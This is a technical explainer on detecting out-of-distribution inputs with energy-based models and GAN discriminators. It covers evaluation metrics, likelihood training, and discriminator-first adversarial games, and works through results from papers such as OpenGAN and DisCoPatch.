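# Out-of-distribution detection with adversarially trained energy-based models

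## What does it mean to flag an input as unlike the training data?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution, and all others are called out-of-distribution, or outliers. The task matters because a classifier assigns a class to every input, even one that resembles nothing in its training set. For example, a network trained only on images of animals and vehicles will still classify a photograph of a house number as one of these, sometimes with near-total confidence.

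Energy-based models (EBMs) are one way to flag inputs unlike the training data. An EBM assigns each input a number, called its energy, which is low for inputs like the training data and high for others, so inputs with high energy can be flagged. The outliers a model catches depend largely on which inputs have their energy raised during training. Adversarial training chooses these inputs by searching for ones that wrongly have low energy. To find them, some systems use a second network that generates imitations of the data, while others alter existing outliers step by step.

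Such warnings matter to safety engineers. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume that training, test and run-time data share one distribution, which is hard to guarantee once a vehicle leaves controlled conditions. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain the engineers built the car for. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the training set may have too few examples for the model to learn it, and Hodge and colleagues count this as out-of-distribution for the model too. Under the stricter definition above, the rare sign is in-distribution but improbable. Whether a detector should flag it depends on what the detector has learned about the data.

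### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score s(x) measures how closely an input x resembles the training data; for an energy-based model, it is the negative energy. The detector accepts x when s(x) exceeds the threshold and flags it otherwise. It errs when it flags an in-distribution input or accepts an outlier. Raising the threshold catches more outliers but also flags more in-distribution inputs.

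Much of the literature treats "in-distribution" as the positive class, whereas medical tests usually treat the abnormal result as positive. The true-positive rate is then the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of outliers that it accepts. A common summary is FPR95, the false-positive rate when the detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Setting that threshold requires only in-distribution data, which is convenient because nobody has a sample of all possible outliers.

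AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counting half. For example, if five in-distribution inputs score 9, 8, 6, 5 and 2, and four outliers score 7, 4, 1 and 0, the in-distribution input scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.8. Accepting at least 95% of the five in-distribution inputs means accepting all five, so the threshold must be below 2. That also accepts the outliers at 7 and 4, which makes FPR95 0.5. If the in-distribution input at 2 is removed, AUROC rises only to 14/16, or 0.875, but FPR95 halves to 0.25 because the threshold can move up to just below 5, which excludes the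 outlier at 4.

FPR95 thus depends heavily on the few in-distribution inputs with the worst scores, and FPR95 and AUROC can rank real detectors differently. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compared two scores on one classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. One score was the classifier's confidence in its top class, and the other was an energy computed from the same outputs. Averaged over six sets of outliers, the energy score reduced FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% but raised AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On images of textures, it improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but lowered AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%.

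An AUROC of 0.5 means that the score ranks in-distribution inputs above outliers no better than chance. An AUROC near 0 means that the score separates the two groups but ranks outliers above in-distribution inputs. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) reports such a case for Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.05 against SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. If one image is drawn from each dataset, the SVHN image therefore has the higher likelihood about 95% of the time. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC against SVHN to 0.95, but the same model scored 0.55 against CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs from other classes, and 0.57 against faces, and reversal would push both below chance. Because a detector's designer does not know in advance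 which kind of outlier will appear, reversing the score is not a reliable fix.

### Energy and probability

An energy becomes a probability density through the formula

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

The exponential makes every value positive, and the partition function, Z, makes the density integrate to one. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) describes density estimation with these models as something like a nonlinear regression problem, in which E can be almost any network with a single output, provided that the integral defining Z is finite.

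This freedom makes Z impractical to compute, because Z sums over every possible input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the sum covers roughly 10 to the power of 7,398 images, and there is no formula that shortens it for a neural network. Detection doesn't require Z, however. Z is the same for every input, so the difference in log-probability between two inputs depends only on the difference between their energies. Inputs can therefore be ranked, and the AUROC calculated, without knowing Z.

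Training is harder. The standard aim, maximum likelihood, is to make the training data as probable as possible under the model. Simply lowering the energy of the data would not do it, because the network could lower the energy everywhere at once. Z prevents this: it grows as energies fall, and it enters the log-probability with a minus sign, log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. Writing ∇θ for the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, the chain rule gives

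∇θ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ exp(−E(x)) · (−∇θE(x)) dx.

The factor exp(−E(x))/Z inside the integral is the model's own density, so the right-hand side is an average of −∇θE over samples from the model. The likelihood gradient is therefore

(average of ∇θE over model samples) − (average of ∇θE over data).

A step along this gradient lowers the energy on data and raises it on inputs to which the model currently assigns high probability. When the model's distribution matches the data distribution, the averages cancel and learning stops. Inputs on which training raises the energy are called contrastive samples. *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) uses the term for points in regions where data are scarce and, in supervised learning, for wrong labels.

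The gradient replaces an impossible integral with a merely difficult problem, that of drawing samples from the model. The usual method is Langevin sampling. It starts from random noise and repeats the step

x ← x − η ∇xE(x) + √(2η) · (fresh Gaussian noise),

where ∇x is now the gradient with respect to the input and η is a small step size. The gradient term moves x downhill in energy, and the noise keeps x from settling in the nearest hollow. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, list this among the standard samplers and note that it is exact only as the step size shrinks to zero. The number of steps would also have to grow without limit. In practice researchers run a few dozen steps, and Song and Kingma warn that gradients from such truncated runs are biased, so the resulting model may not match the data distribution.

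In some detectors, "energy" refers to a quantity that involves no model of the inputs. An ordinary classifier with K classes computes K raw outputs, or logits, f1 to fK, and E(x) = −log(exp f1(x) + … + exp fK(x)) combines them into one number. Grathwohl and colleagues interpret this number as the energy of a density over inputs and train the network to model that density, adding the likelihood gradient, estimated with Langevin samples, to the gradient of the usual classification loss. They call the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. Liu and colleagues apply the same formula, with an optional temperature, to a classifier that has had no such training. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image has energy −11.19 and a house number −7.11, although the classifier's confidence is 1.0 for the first and 0.99 for the second. They describe the score as theoretically aligned with the density of the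 inputs, but classification training does not guarantee this, because adding the same constant to all K logits of an input shifts its energy without changing its class probabilities or the loss. Liu and colleagues also offer a version fine-tuned on auxiliary outliers, which does control the energy. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the optimal energy for that version is a linear function of the probability that x comes from the training distribution rather than the auxiliary outliers, which makes it in effect a two-class discriminator and not a density.

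Proper likelihood training does not guarantee a good detector either. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, retrained JEM on CIFAR-10 with two random seeds. Against SVHN, the last stable checkpoints reached AUROCs of 0.568 and 0.608, compared with 0.67 in the original paper. One run was below 0.5 at five of its seven measured checkpoints, and the other fell as low as 0.338 early on. Classification accuracy was a poor guide to AUROC, since in one run it was 92.08% when AUROC was 0.418 and 92.88% when AUROC was 0.568. All four of Knopov's runs, two with Langevin sampling and two with a modified sampler, collapsed between epochs 115 and 132. Two seeds per method is a small sample, though the collapse matches an instability the original paper described. The sampler also used far less noise than the formula above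 calls for, 0.01 instead of about 1.41 at a step size of 1, so each chain was close to plain descent on the energy.

### Discriminators, densities and supports

A discriminator is a network D that outputs a value between 0 and 1, high on real data and low on contrasting samples. Its last operation is normally the sigmoid function, D(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))), applied to a logit f(x) that can be any real number. Setting E(x) = −f(x) turns the discriminator into an energy function. D equals 1/2 exactly where the energy is zero. Because the sigmoid is strictly increasing, D and −E rank inputs in the same order and therefore have the same AUROC.

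The meaning of this energy depends on the samples that D was trained to distinguish from the data. Suppose D is trained on equal numbers of data samples, with density p(x), and noise samples from a fixed distribution with density n(x). By Bayes' rule, the optimal discriminator is D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + n(x)), and its logit is f(x) = log p(x) − log n(x). If the noise is uniform over the input space, −f is the energy of the data density up to a constant. With any other noise, −f is the energy of the ratio p(x)/n(x), so an input can score as familiar merely because the noise rarely produced anything like it.

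Some training schemes aim to learn only the support of the data distribution, the set of inputs where it puts any probability, rather than its density. For example, inputs might be points on a line, with 99% of the data spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the remaining 1% spread evenly between 3 and 4. A model that has learned the density assigns an energy of about 0.01 between 0 and 1, about 4.6 between 3 and 4, and infinity everywhere else. A model that has learned the support assigns the same low energy to both intervals and a single higher energy everywhere else. Dai and Du write an energy of this kind as 0 inside a set and a large constant C outside it.

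The European traffic sign of Hodge and colleagues belongs in the rare stretch. With the density model, a threshold that accepts 99% of ordinary inputs may flag every point between 3 and 4. A support model accepts those points as readily as any others, so it cannot be used to identify them as unusual. In this idealised example, both models can still separate a point at 2, in the gap, from all the data. A real network cannot assign infinite energy to the gap. If it assigns an energy of 5, the density model has a margin of only 0.4 between the gap and the rare data. The distinction matters only where the data leave part of the space empty. A bell curve, for example, is positive everywhere, so its support is the whole line.

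### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

Dai and Du use adversarial training to replace the Langevin sampler. A second network, the sampler, produces the contrastive samples in a single pass. It learns to produce samples with low energy, while the energy function learns to assign those samples higher energy. A term that rewards variety keeps the sampler from repeatedly producing the same lowest-energy input. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a discriminator, have the same structure without that term.

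In research on robust classifiers the phrase means training on inputs that someone has altered on purpose. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as

min over θ of the average, over data (x, y), of max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Here L is the loss on an input with label y, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. The attack is an optimisation procedure that starts afresh from each example, without a generator.

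The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). Against a discriminator with logit f, the attacker takes an outlier x, sets x′ = x, and repeats

x′ ← Proj( x′ + λ ∇xf(x′) / ‖∇xf(x′)‖ ).

Each repetition moves x′ a distance λ in the direction in which f rises fastest, which is the direction of falling energy. If the step takes x′ further than the perturbation radius ε from the original x, Proj returns it to the nearest point within that radius. The meaning of ε depends on how distance is measured. Mądry and colleagues limit the change to any single pixel value, while others limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 each gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.66.

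PGD can also generate contrastive samples for training an energy-based model. Grathwohl and colleagues had already noted that adversarial training resembles Langevin-based training, since both use gradients to find inputs that strongly activate the network and then train it to respond less to them. Yin, Li and Rohde made the link explicit in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (2022). They trained a discriminator to separate real data from auxiliary outliers that PGD had moved towards high D, a procedure known as binary adversarial training, and argued that the resulting energy captures the support of the data rather than its density. Yin et al. (2026) replace JEM's Langevin samples with PGD samples in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* and report stable training on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

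PGD also provides a stricter test of a detector. In worst-case OOD detection, the attacker may alter each outlier within the radius ε but can't change in-distribution inputs, and each outlier counts at the highest familiarity score the attacker can reach. In the small example above, suppose the attacker can raise every outlier's score by 3, from 7, 4, 1 and 0 to 10, 7, 4 and 3. The in-distribution input now scores higher in only 10 of the 20 pairs, so AUROC falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and a threshold that accepts all five in-distribution inputs also accepts every outlier.

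A measured worst-case AUROC is only an upper bound on the true one, because PGD can miss the most damaging change to an image. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that the gap is small. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, though they were attacking classifiers, not detectors. Yin and colleagues tested their own detector with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They also quote earlier results under the same settings for Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about unmodified auxiliary outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of 0.994 against ordinary SVHN images of house numbers and 0.006 against altered ones, so the altered images almost always scored as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 photographs.

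## Does a GAN's discriminator recognise unfamiliar inputs?

People usually train a GAN for its generator, but the discriminator also looks usable as an OOD detector because its logit can serve as a familiarity score. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025), a survey, describes how engineers train the GAN on normal data only, then feed each test input directly to the discriminator and treat its output as the likelihood that the input is real. Whether this works depends on what GAN training requires of the discriminator on inputs away from the training data.

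### The best discriminator for a fixed generator

The generator G turns random noise z into an input G(z). The GAN objective is

min over G, max over D of: (average over data of log D(x)) + (average over z of log(1 − D(G(z)))).

Let p_data be the density of the data and p_g the density of the generator's output. The two averages then combine into one integral:

U(D, p_g) = ∫ [ p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) ] dx.

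Suppose the generator is fixed and D is flexible enough to take any value at any point. The expression in brackets at a given x depends on D only at that x, so each point can be maximised separately. With a = p_data(x), b = p_g(x) and y = D(x), the task is to maximise a log y + b log(1 − y). The derivative, a/y − b/(1 − y), is zero at y = a/(a + b), and this is a maximum because the function is concave. The best discriminator is therefore

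D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

This is the earlier formula for fixed noise, with p_g in place of the noise density, but p_g changes throughout training. Substituting D* into the integral gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. The generator therefore minimises the objective by matching the data distribution exactly, and D* is then 1/2 wherever the data lie. Where both densities are zero, the expression in brackets is zero for every value of D, so the objective does not determine D there.

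In the earlier example of points on a line, 99% of the data lie between 0 and 1 and 1% between 3 and 4. Suppose that partway through training the generator spreads its output evenly between 0 and 2, with density 0.5. Then D* is 0.99/1.49, or about 0.66, between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 2. Between 3 and 4 it is 1, so the rarest data get the highest score because the generator produces nothing there. At 2.5 or at 10 the formula gives 0/0, and any value is optimal. Once the generator matches the data, D* is 1/2 on both intervals that contain data, and any value is optimal everywhere else, including between 1 and 2, where the objective had earlier required 0.

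At that point the discriminator gives every in-distribution input a score of 1/2. AUROC then equals the share of outliers that score below 1/2, with ties counting half, so the objective is compatible with any AUROC from 0 to 1. In a real network, an outlier's score depends on the architecture, the initial weights and any remaining effects of earlier training.

GANs seldom reach this endpoint in practice, so a trained discriminator can usually still tell some inputs apart. However, it has learned to reject the current generator's output, which might be smeared shapes early in training and slightly wrong textures later. These need not resemble the outliers that a detector has to catch in use. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that GAN images often differ sharply from real ones in their fine detail (high-frequency content), and that discriminators then rely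 too heavily on it. Such a discriminator might flag an image with odd fine detail but accept a sharp photograph of an object absent from its training data.

### A simulation of the generator-first game

Yin, Li and Rohde (2020), in *Analyzing and Improving Generative Adversarial Training for Generative Modeling and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, simulated the GAN game in two dimensions, using a cloud of movable points instead of a generator network. The cloud started in the lower left corner of a square. They trained D to convergence to separate the data from the cloud, moved every cloud point one small step in the direction in which D rose fastest, and repeated this until the cloud matched the data. This is the minimax, or generator-first, order of play, because D always responds to a cloud that is already in place.

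The cloud matched the data in all four runs shown, each with a different initialisation of D. Away from the data, D differed from run to run. Its values across the square ranged from roughly 0 to 0.8 in one run and from roughly 0.3 to 1 in another. Once the cloud matches the data, D should in theory be 1/2 on the data, so a value near 1 would be in an empty part of the square. A detector would rate an input there as more familiar than the data.

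In the supplement to their 2022 paper, Yin and colleagues repeated the simulation with the cloud starting either spread over the whole square or in the corner. The cloud matched the data both times, but they describe D as undefined away from the data only for the corner start. This is plausibly because D had learned to reject points in every part of the square before the spread-out cloud moved inwards. The data in this version follow a bell curve, whose density is positive everywhere, so in principle D* has a definite value across the whole plane. But a finite sample contains no points in the far corners, and D can't learn about places where it has no samples. Yin and colleagues conclude that such a discriminator may not be very useful for OOD detection.

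They attribute the problem to the order of play. When the discriminator moves second, the adversary's distribution is already fixed, so the discriminator's values outside that distribution and the data cannot affect the payoff. If the discriminator had to move first, the adversary could exploit a high value anywhere, so the optimal discriminator would output at most 1/2 outside the data.

### Energy-based GANs

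Replacing the probability D(x) with an energy does not solve the problem. In *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun defined the energy c(x) as the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Training the autoencoder lowers the energy on data and raises it on generated samples up to a margin m, while the generator learns to produce samples with low energy.

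Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out the best energy function for this objective. For a fixed generator, the discriminator maximises at each point

p_g(x) · min(0, c(x) − m) − p_data(x) · c(x).

Between c = 0 and c = m this is a straight line with slope p_g(x) − p_data(x). The best energy is therefore 0 where the data are denser than the generated samples and m where they are less dense. Where the densities are equal, the line is flat and every energy from 0 to m is equally good. Where both densities are zero, any non-negative energy will do. So once the generator matches the data, the objective does not determine the energy anywhere, whereas the ordinary GAN objective still fixes D at 1/2 on the data.

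Dai and colleagues also explain why the energy function could not stay useful. Suppose the generator matches the data and the energy still reflects their density, so that, as in the example on the line, it is 0.01 between 0 and 1 and 4.6 between 3 and 4. The generator is trained only to lower the energy of its samples, so it would move its output from the second interval to the first and stop matching the data. It can keep matching the data only if the energy is the same at every data point, in which case the energy contains no information about density.

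Their repair gives the generator a second training signal. The new objective is

max over c, min over p_g of: (average of c over generated samples) − (average of c over data) + K(p_g),

where K is a convex function of the generator's distribution. Their main choice for K is negative entropy, the sum of p_g(x) log p_g(x) over all inputs. Entropy is larger when a distribution is more spread out, so this term rewards variety. For a given c, setting the derivative with respect to p_g(x) to zero gives c(x) + log p_g(x) + constant = 0, so the generator's best response is to make p_g(x) proportional to exp(−c(x)). The generator then matches the data exactly when

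c*(x) = −log p_data(x) + constant,

which is the energy of the data density. Low energy attracts the generator's output and the entropy term pushes it apart, and at the optimum the two cancel, so the energy no longer has to be flat.

For a general K, Dai and colleagues prove that

c*(x) = −∂K/∂p_g(x) + constant + μ(x),

with the derivative taken at p_g = p_data. The extra term μ(x) is zero on the support of the data and an undetermined non-negative number elsewhere. The proof assumes a finite set of possible inputs and networks of unlimited capacity. If K is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the energy becomes −p_data(x) plus a constant and μ(x). Carried over to the example with the constant set to zero, this gives −0.99 on the common data, −0.01 on the rare data and at least 0 everywhere else. Outliers then rank behind all the data, though the gap to the rare data may be only 0.01.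 Without K, only μ(x) remains, and outliers may tie with the data. In the entropy version, an empty point strictly needs infinite energy, because a finite energy would leave the generator some probability there.

Because μ(x) cannot be negative, an outlier cannot rank ahead of the data at the exact optimum. This guarantee holds because the maximum over c is outside the minimum, so the energy function is chosen first. The analysis of the 2016 objective fixes the generator first, and there an empty point may have any non-negative energy, including 0. Dai and colleagues show that adding K to an ordinary GAN would not help either, because the best GAN discriminator depends only on the ratio p_data/p_g, which is 1 on all the data once the generator matches them.

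The entropy of a generator network is hard to compute, so Dai and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses each sample's nearest neighbours to estimate how to spread the samples out. The other, a variational method, trains an extra network to infer the noise z behind each sample. They tested both on artificial two-dimensional data with known densities. They converted each energy function into a density on a 100-by-100 grid and measured that density's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density (zero means a perfect match).

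| Data | GAN | Energy-based GAN without K | Entropy, variational | Entropy, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal clusters | 2.06 | 2.11 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Two clusters, 90% and 10% | 2.50 | 2.51 | 1.34 | 0.33 |
| Two spirals | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

The entropy term improved the energy function on every dataset. The GAN's failure was mostly in its discriminator. On the two uneven clusters, its generator had a divergence of only 0.05 from the true density. However, the variational approximation of the entropy term gave the 10% cluster lower energy than the 90% cluster, reversing the correct order. The nearest-neighbour approximation relies on ordinary distance, which Dai and colleagues call a poor measure in high dimensions. For colour photographs, they used the variational approximation and judged only the quality of the generated images.

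They also trained models on handwritten 1s and used them to rank 500 real and 500 generated images by energy. With the nearest-neighbour entropy term, the images ranked as most familiar looked like the average 1, and those ranked as least familiar were steeply slanted or unusually thick or thin. The GAN and the energy-based GAN without an entropy term showed no such clear order. This is evidence that the energy can capture how typical a digit is, but the experiment did not test OOD detection because it included no images of anything other than 1s.

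### OpenGAN and the choice of a checkpoint

Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, tested whether GAN discriminators could be used for open-set recognition, in which a classifier knows a fixed list of classes and must flag inputs from any other class. They cite five earlier studies in which GAN discriminators performed poorly, and suggest unstable training as the cause. They also note that, in theory, a perfectly trained discriminator would be useless for this task because it could not tell real data from generated data.

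The full OpenGAN trains a discriminator on in-distribution data, real outliers and generated samples. A variant, OpenGAN-0, leaves out the real outliers and is therefore an ordinary GAN. Training produces a series of versions of the discriminator, called checkpoints, and the important step is choosing which one to keep. Kong and Ramanan tried the last checkpoint and the one with the lowest training error, and neither worked. How well a checkpoint separated real from generated data was a poor predictor of how well it separated in-distribution data from real outliers. They therefore scored every checkpoint on a validation set containing real outliers and kept the best, so OpenGAN-0 still needs some examples of outliers even though it does not train on them.

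Kong and Ramanan built each system in two forms, one that takes raw pixels and one that takes features, the internal representation a trained classifier computes just before its output. In the first experiment, six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were in-distribution and the other four were outliers. OpenGAN-0 reached an AUROC of 0.971 on pixels and 0.973 on features. On TinyImageNet, with 20 classes in-distribution and 180 as outliers, it reached 0.795 on pixels and 0.907 on features. These scores are probably too high, because Kong and Ramanan appear to have chosen the checkpoint and measured its AUROC on the same images.

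A second experiment avoids this problem. Kong and Ramanan treated all of TinyImageNet as in-distribution, chose the checkpoint using outliers from one dataset, and tested it on outliers from others. Over the twelve pairings in which the two outlier datasets differed, AUROC averages 0.980 on features and 0.944 on pixels. The pixel average includes one large failure. The discriminator chosen using CIFAR-10 images scored 0.550 against handwritten digits, while the one chosen using house numbers scored 0.993. A detector's designer could not know in advance which validation set would work better.

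The features explain part of OpenGAN's success. A Gaussian mixture, a much simpler density model, averaged 0.945 on the same features in a closely related comparison, while the full OpenGAN averaged 0.984. Training with generated samples worked better than training on real outliers alone. A two-class network trained on features of real outliers, with no generator, averaged 0.918 across datasets, while OpenGAN-0 averaged 0.984 without training on real outliers. Both averages include pairings where the outlier dataset used for testing was also used for selection or training.

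The third experiment used Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with every pixel labelled by hand. The outliers were pixels from objects outside the 19 standard classes, such as strollers. OpenGAN-0 had an AUROC of 0.709 on features and 0.549 on pixels, although the validation outliers came from the same kind of scene. The segmentation network's confidence in its top class did slightly better, at 0.721. A two-class network trained on real outlier pixels did much better, at 0.861. Adding generated samples to its training data, which gives the full OpenGAN, raised this to 0.885.

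### A discriminator tested on ImageNet in 2025

DisCoPatch, Caetano and colleagues' detector, replaces the usual generator with a variational autoencoder, which can rebuild a real image from a compressed code or produce a new one from random noise. The discriminator learns to separate real images from the rebuilt and new ones. The in-distribution data were ImageNet-1K, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

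The discriminator's results depend heavily on batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each internal feature using a mean and a standard deviation. During training, the network computes these statistics from the current batch of images. In normal use, it applies stored averages instead. With the stored averages, a discriminator trained on whole images had an AUROC of 0.384 against outliers similar to ImageNet photographs and 0.345 against more distant ones, both below chance.

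With statistics computed from the test batch, AUROC rose to 0.649 and 0.709 for single images, and to 1.000 and 0.981 for batches of 256. But each of those batches contained either only in-distribution images or only outliers. The batch scores therefore show that the network can classify a group of images known to be all of one kind, which is much easier than classifying a single image.

DisCoPatch avoids this by cutting each test image into 64 random patches and treating them as a batch. It reached an AUROC of 0.951 on similar outliers and 0.966 on distant ones, while the best of the other detectors reached 0.897 and 0.978. Its advantage on similar outliers depends on the measure. On NINCO, one of the two datasets of similar outliers, DisCoPatch had a slightly higher AUROC than the detector NNGuide (0.943 against 0.937) but a worse FPR95 (39.0% against 28.9%).

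Shared batch statistics are only part of the explanation. Caetano and colleagues retrained DisCoPatch with two other types of layer that normalise each patch separately. One reached an AUROC of 0.850 on similar outliers and 0.810 on distant ones, and the other reached 0.928 and 0.937. Batch normalisation helped most on ImageNet photographs that had been blurred, covered in noise or otherwise corrupted, where it reached 0.972, compared with 0.862 for the better alternative. The paper's abstract gives 0.955 instead of 0.972 for the same task. Caetano and colleagues attribute this strong result partly to the discriminator having learned to reject the autoencoder's rebuilt images, which lack fine detail, as blurred photographs do.

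## What changes when the discriminator has to commit first?

In the standard GAN analysis, the generator commits first and the discriminator responds, which leaves the discriminator's values undetermined on many outliers. Yin and colleagues (2022) reverse this order in their analysis of binary adversarial training. The discriminator D commits to a value for every possible input, and an adversary that can see all of these values then chooses where to put the contrastive samples.

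### The discriminator-first game

The payoff has the same form as in a GAN. If p_T is the distribution of the contrastive samples, the payoff is

U(D, p_T) = (average over data of log D(x)) + (average over p_T of log(1 − D(x))),

and the maximin problem is

max over D, min over p_T of U(D, p_T).

The link to binary adversarial training requires two idealisations. In that procedure, PGD moves each auxiliary outlier towards higher D, usually within a radius ε. Yin and colleagues remove the radius, so an outlier can move to any input. Moving the outliers then amounts to choosing p_T, regardless of where they started. Yin and colleagues also assume that the adversary always finds its best response, whereas real PGD takes a limited number of steps and can get stuck at a local maximum of D.

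Under these assumptions, Proposition 1 in Yin and colleagues gives the game's value as −log 4, about −1.386. The best discriminator D equals 1/2 on the support of the data and at most 1/2 everywhere else. The adversary's samples may lie anywhere that D equals 1/2. The short proof is in the paper's supplement.

Fix any discriminator and let α be its highest value over all inputs. The adversary wants log(1 − D) to be as low as possible on its samples, and log(1 − D) falls as D rises. Its best reply is therefore to put every sample where D = α, which leaves a payoff of

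(average over data of log D(x)) + log(1 − α).

No data point can have a value above α, so the first term is at most log α. The payoff is therefore at most

log α + log(1 − α) = log( α(1 − α) ).

The product α(1 − α) is largest at α = 1/2, where it is 1/4. So no discriminator can guarantee a value above log(1/4) = −log 4.

D reaches the limit of −log 4 only if its highest value is exactly 1/2 and it takes that value on all the data. Any discriminator that meets both conditions reaches the limit, however low its values are outside the support of the data. The adversary's samples then lie where D is highest. They could match the data distribution or equally well sit on a single training image.

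In 2020, Yin and colleagues gave a more intuitive version of the argument. If D is above 1/2 at some input q, the adversary can put all its samples on q and push the payoff below −log 4. If D is below 1/2 on some of the data, the payoff's first term falls instead. When the data are continuous, a low value at a single data point doesn't affect the payoff, because that point has probability zero, but a high value at a single point can lower it, because the adversary can move all its samples there. If D is 1/2 on the data and 0.51 at q, the payoff falls by 0.02. At 0.9 it falls by 1.61, and as D(q) approaches 1 the drop grows without limit, regardless of the size of the region where D is high.

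### An example with three possible inputs

Suppose the only possible inputs are A, B and C, with data probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so C is the only outlier. The table compares five discriminators. "D first" is the payoff after the adversary's best reply, and "generator first" is the payoff when the generator has already committed to the data distribution. AUROC measures how well each discriminator separates the data from C.

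| D at A, B, C | Adversary's best reply | Payoff, D first | Payoff, generator first | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | All on C | −2.996 | −1.386 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Anywhere | −1.386 | −1.386 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | Any mix of A and B | −1.386 | −1.386 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | All on A | −1.482 | −1.415 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | All on A | −1.815 | −1.561 | 1 |

For the discriminator that rates C at 0.9, the average of log D over the data is log 0.5, or −0.693. If it has to commit first, the adversary moves everything to C and adds log 0.1, or −2.303, for a total of −2.996. If the generator has already committed to the data distribution, it produces nothing at C, so the discriminator gets −1.386 whatever value it assigns there. This discriminator always ranks the outlier above the data, which makes it the worst possible detector.

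The last two rows show why the optimal D contains no information about density. Both discriminators rate the common input A above the rarer input B. This makes A the adversary's single best target, and the discriminator loses more there than it gains from the data. With values of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, its guaranteed value is only −1.815. The adversary forces D to be the same across the whole support, which is why Yin and colleagues describe the resulting energy as a model of the support rather than the density.

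The payoff is also a poor measure of detection performance. The discriminator in the last row ranks C below both data points and has a perfect AUROC, but its payoff is worse than that of the discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere and detects nothing.

### What a detector gains from the result

At the exact optimum of the discriminator-first game, every in-distribution input scores 1/2 and no outlier scores higher, so AUROC lies between 0.5 and 1. The optimal detector therefore cannot be worse than chance, whereas in the generator-first game it can. The same limit applies in worst-case OOD detection, because an attacker who alters an outlier cannot raise its score above 1/2.

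The guarantee is limited because "at most 1/2" includes 1/2 itself, so a discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every input meets every condition in the proof. Its payoff is log(1/2) + log(1/2) = −log 4, which is optimal, so training could in principle produce this discriminator. Its AUROC is 0.5 against any set of outliers, and its FPR95 is 1 because any threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs also accepts every outlier.

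The 2020 paper by Yin and colleagues does not address this possibility. Its version of Proposition 1 has "at most 1/2", but its comparison with GANs describes the ideal discriminator as strictly below 1/2 outside the support, and its discussion of applications uses the strict inequality to explain why D can identify outliers. The strict version would follow from a separate claim in the paper, that training removes every local maximum of D outside the support. If D never exceeds 1/2, an outlier where D is exactly 1/2 is a local maximum, counting ties. But that claim is about what a training procedure converges to, and it does not follow from the order of play alone. The 2022 paper keeps "at most 1/2" in both the proposition and the comparison with GANs.

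For some data, the constant discriminator is the only optimum. A bell curve's support is the whole space, so the proposition requires D = 1/2 everywhere. Yin and colleagues used bell-curve data in their 2022 two-dimensional simulation of discriminator-first training. When the contrastive samples started from points across the whole square, the plotted values of D ranged from 0.5079 to 0.5084 before training and from 0.4972 to 0.4984 afterwards. The trained discriminator was highest around the data, so it could still rank inputs, however small the differences. But its energy varied by only about 0.005, and the exact solution has no variation, so the useful slope came from training with finite samples and a limited number of updates.

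A finite training set creates the opposite problem. Its support is only the training images, and Yin and colleagues noted in 2020 that an exact solution would equal 1/2 only at those images. A new photograph from the same distribution would fall outside the support, where D may take any value up to 1/2, so an optimal detector could flag it. A useful detector has to generalise from the training images to others like them, and the proposition does not address how a network does this.

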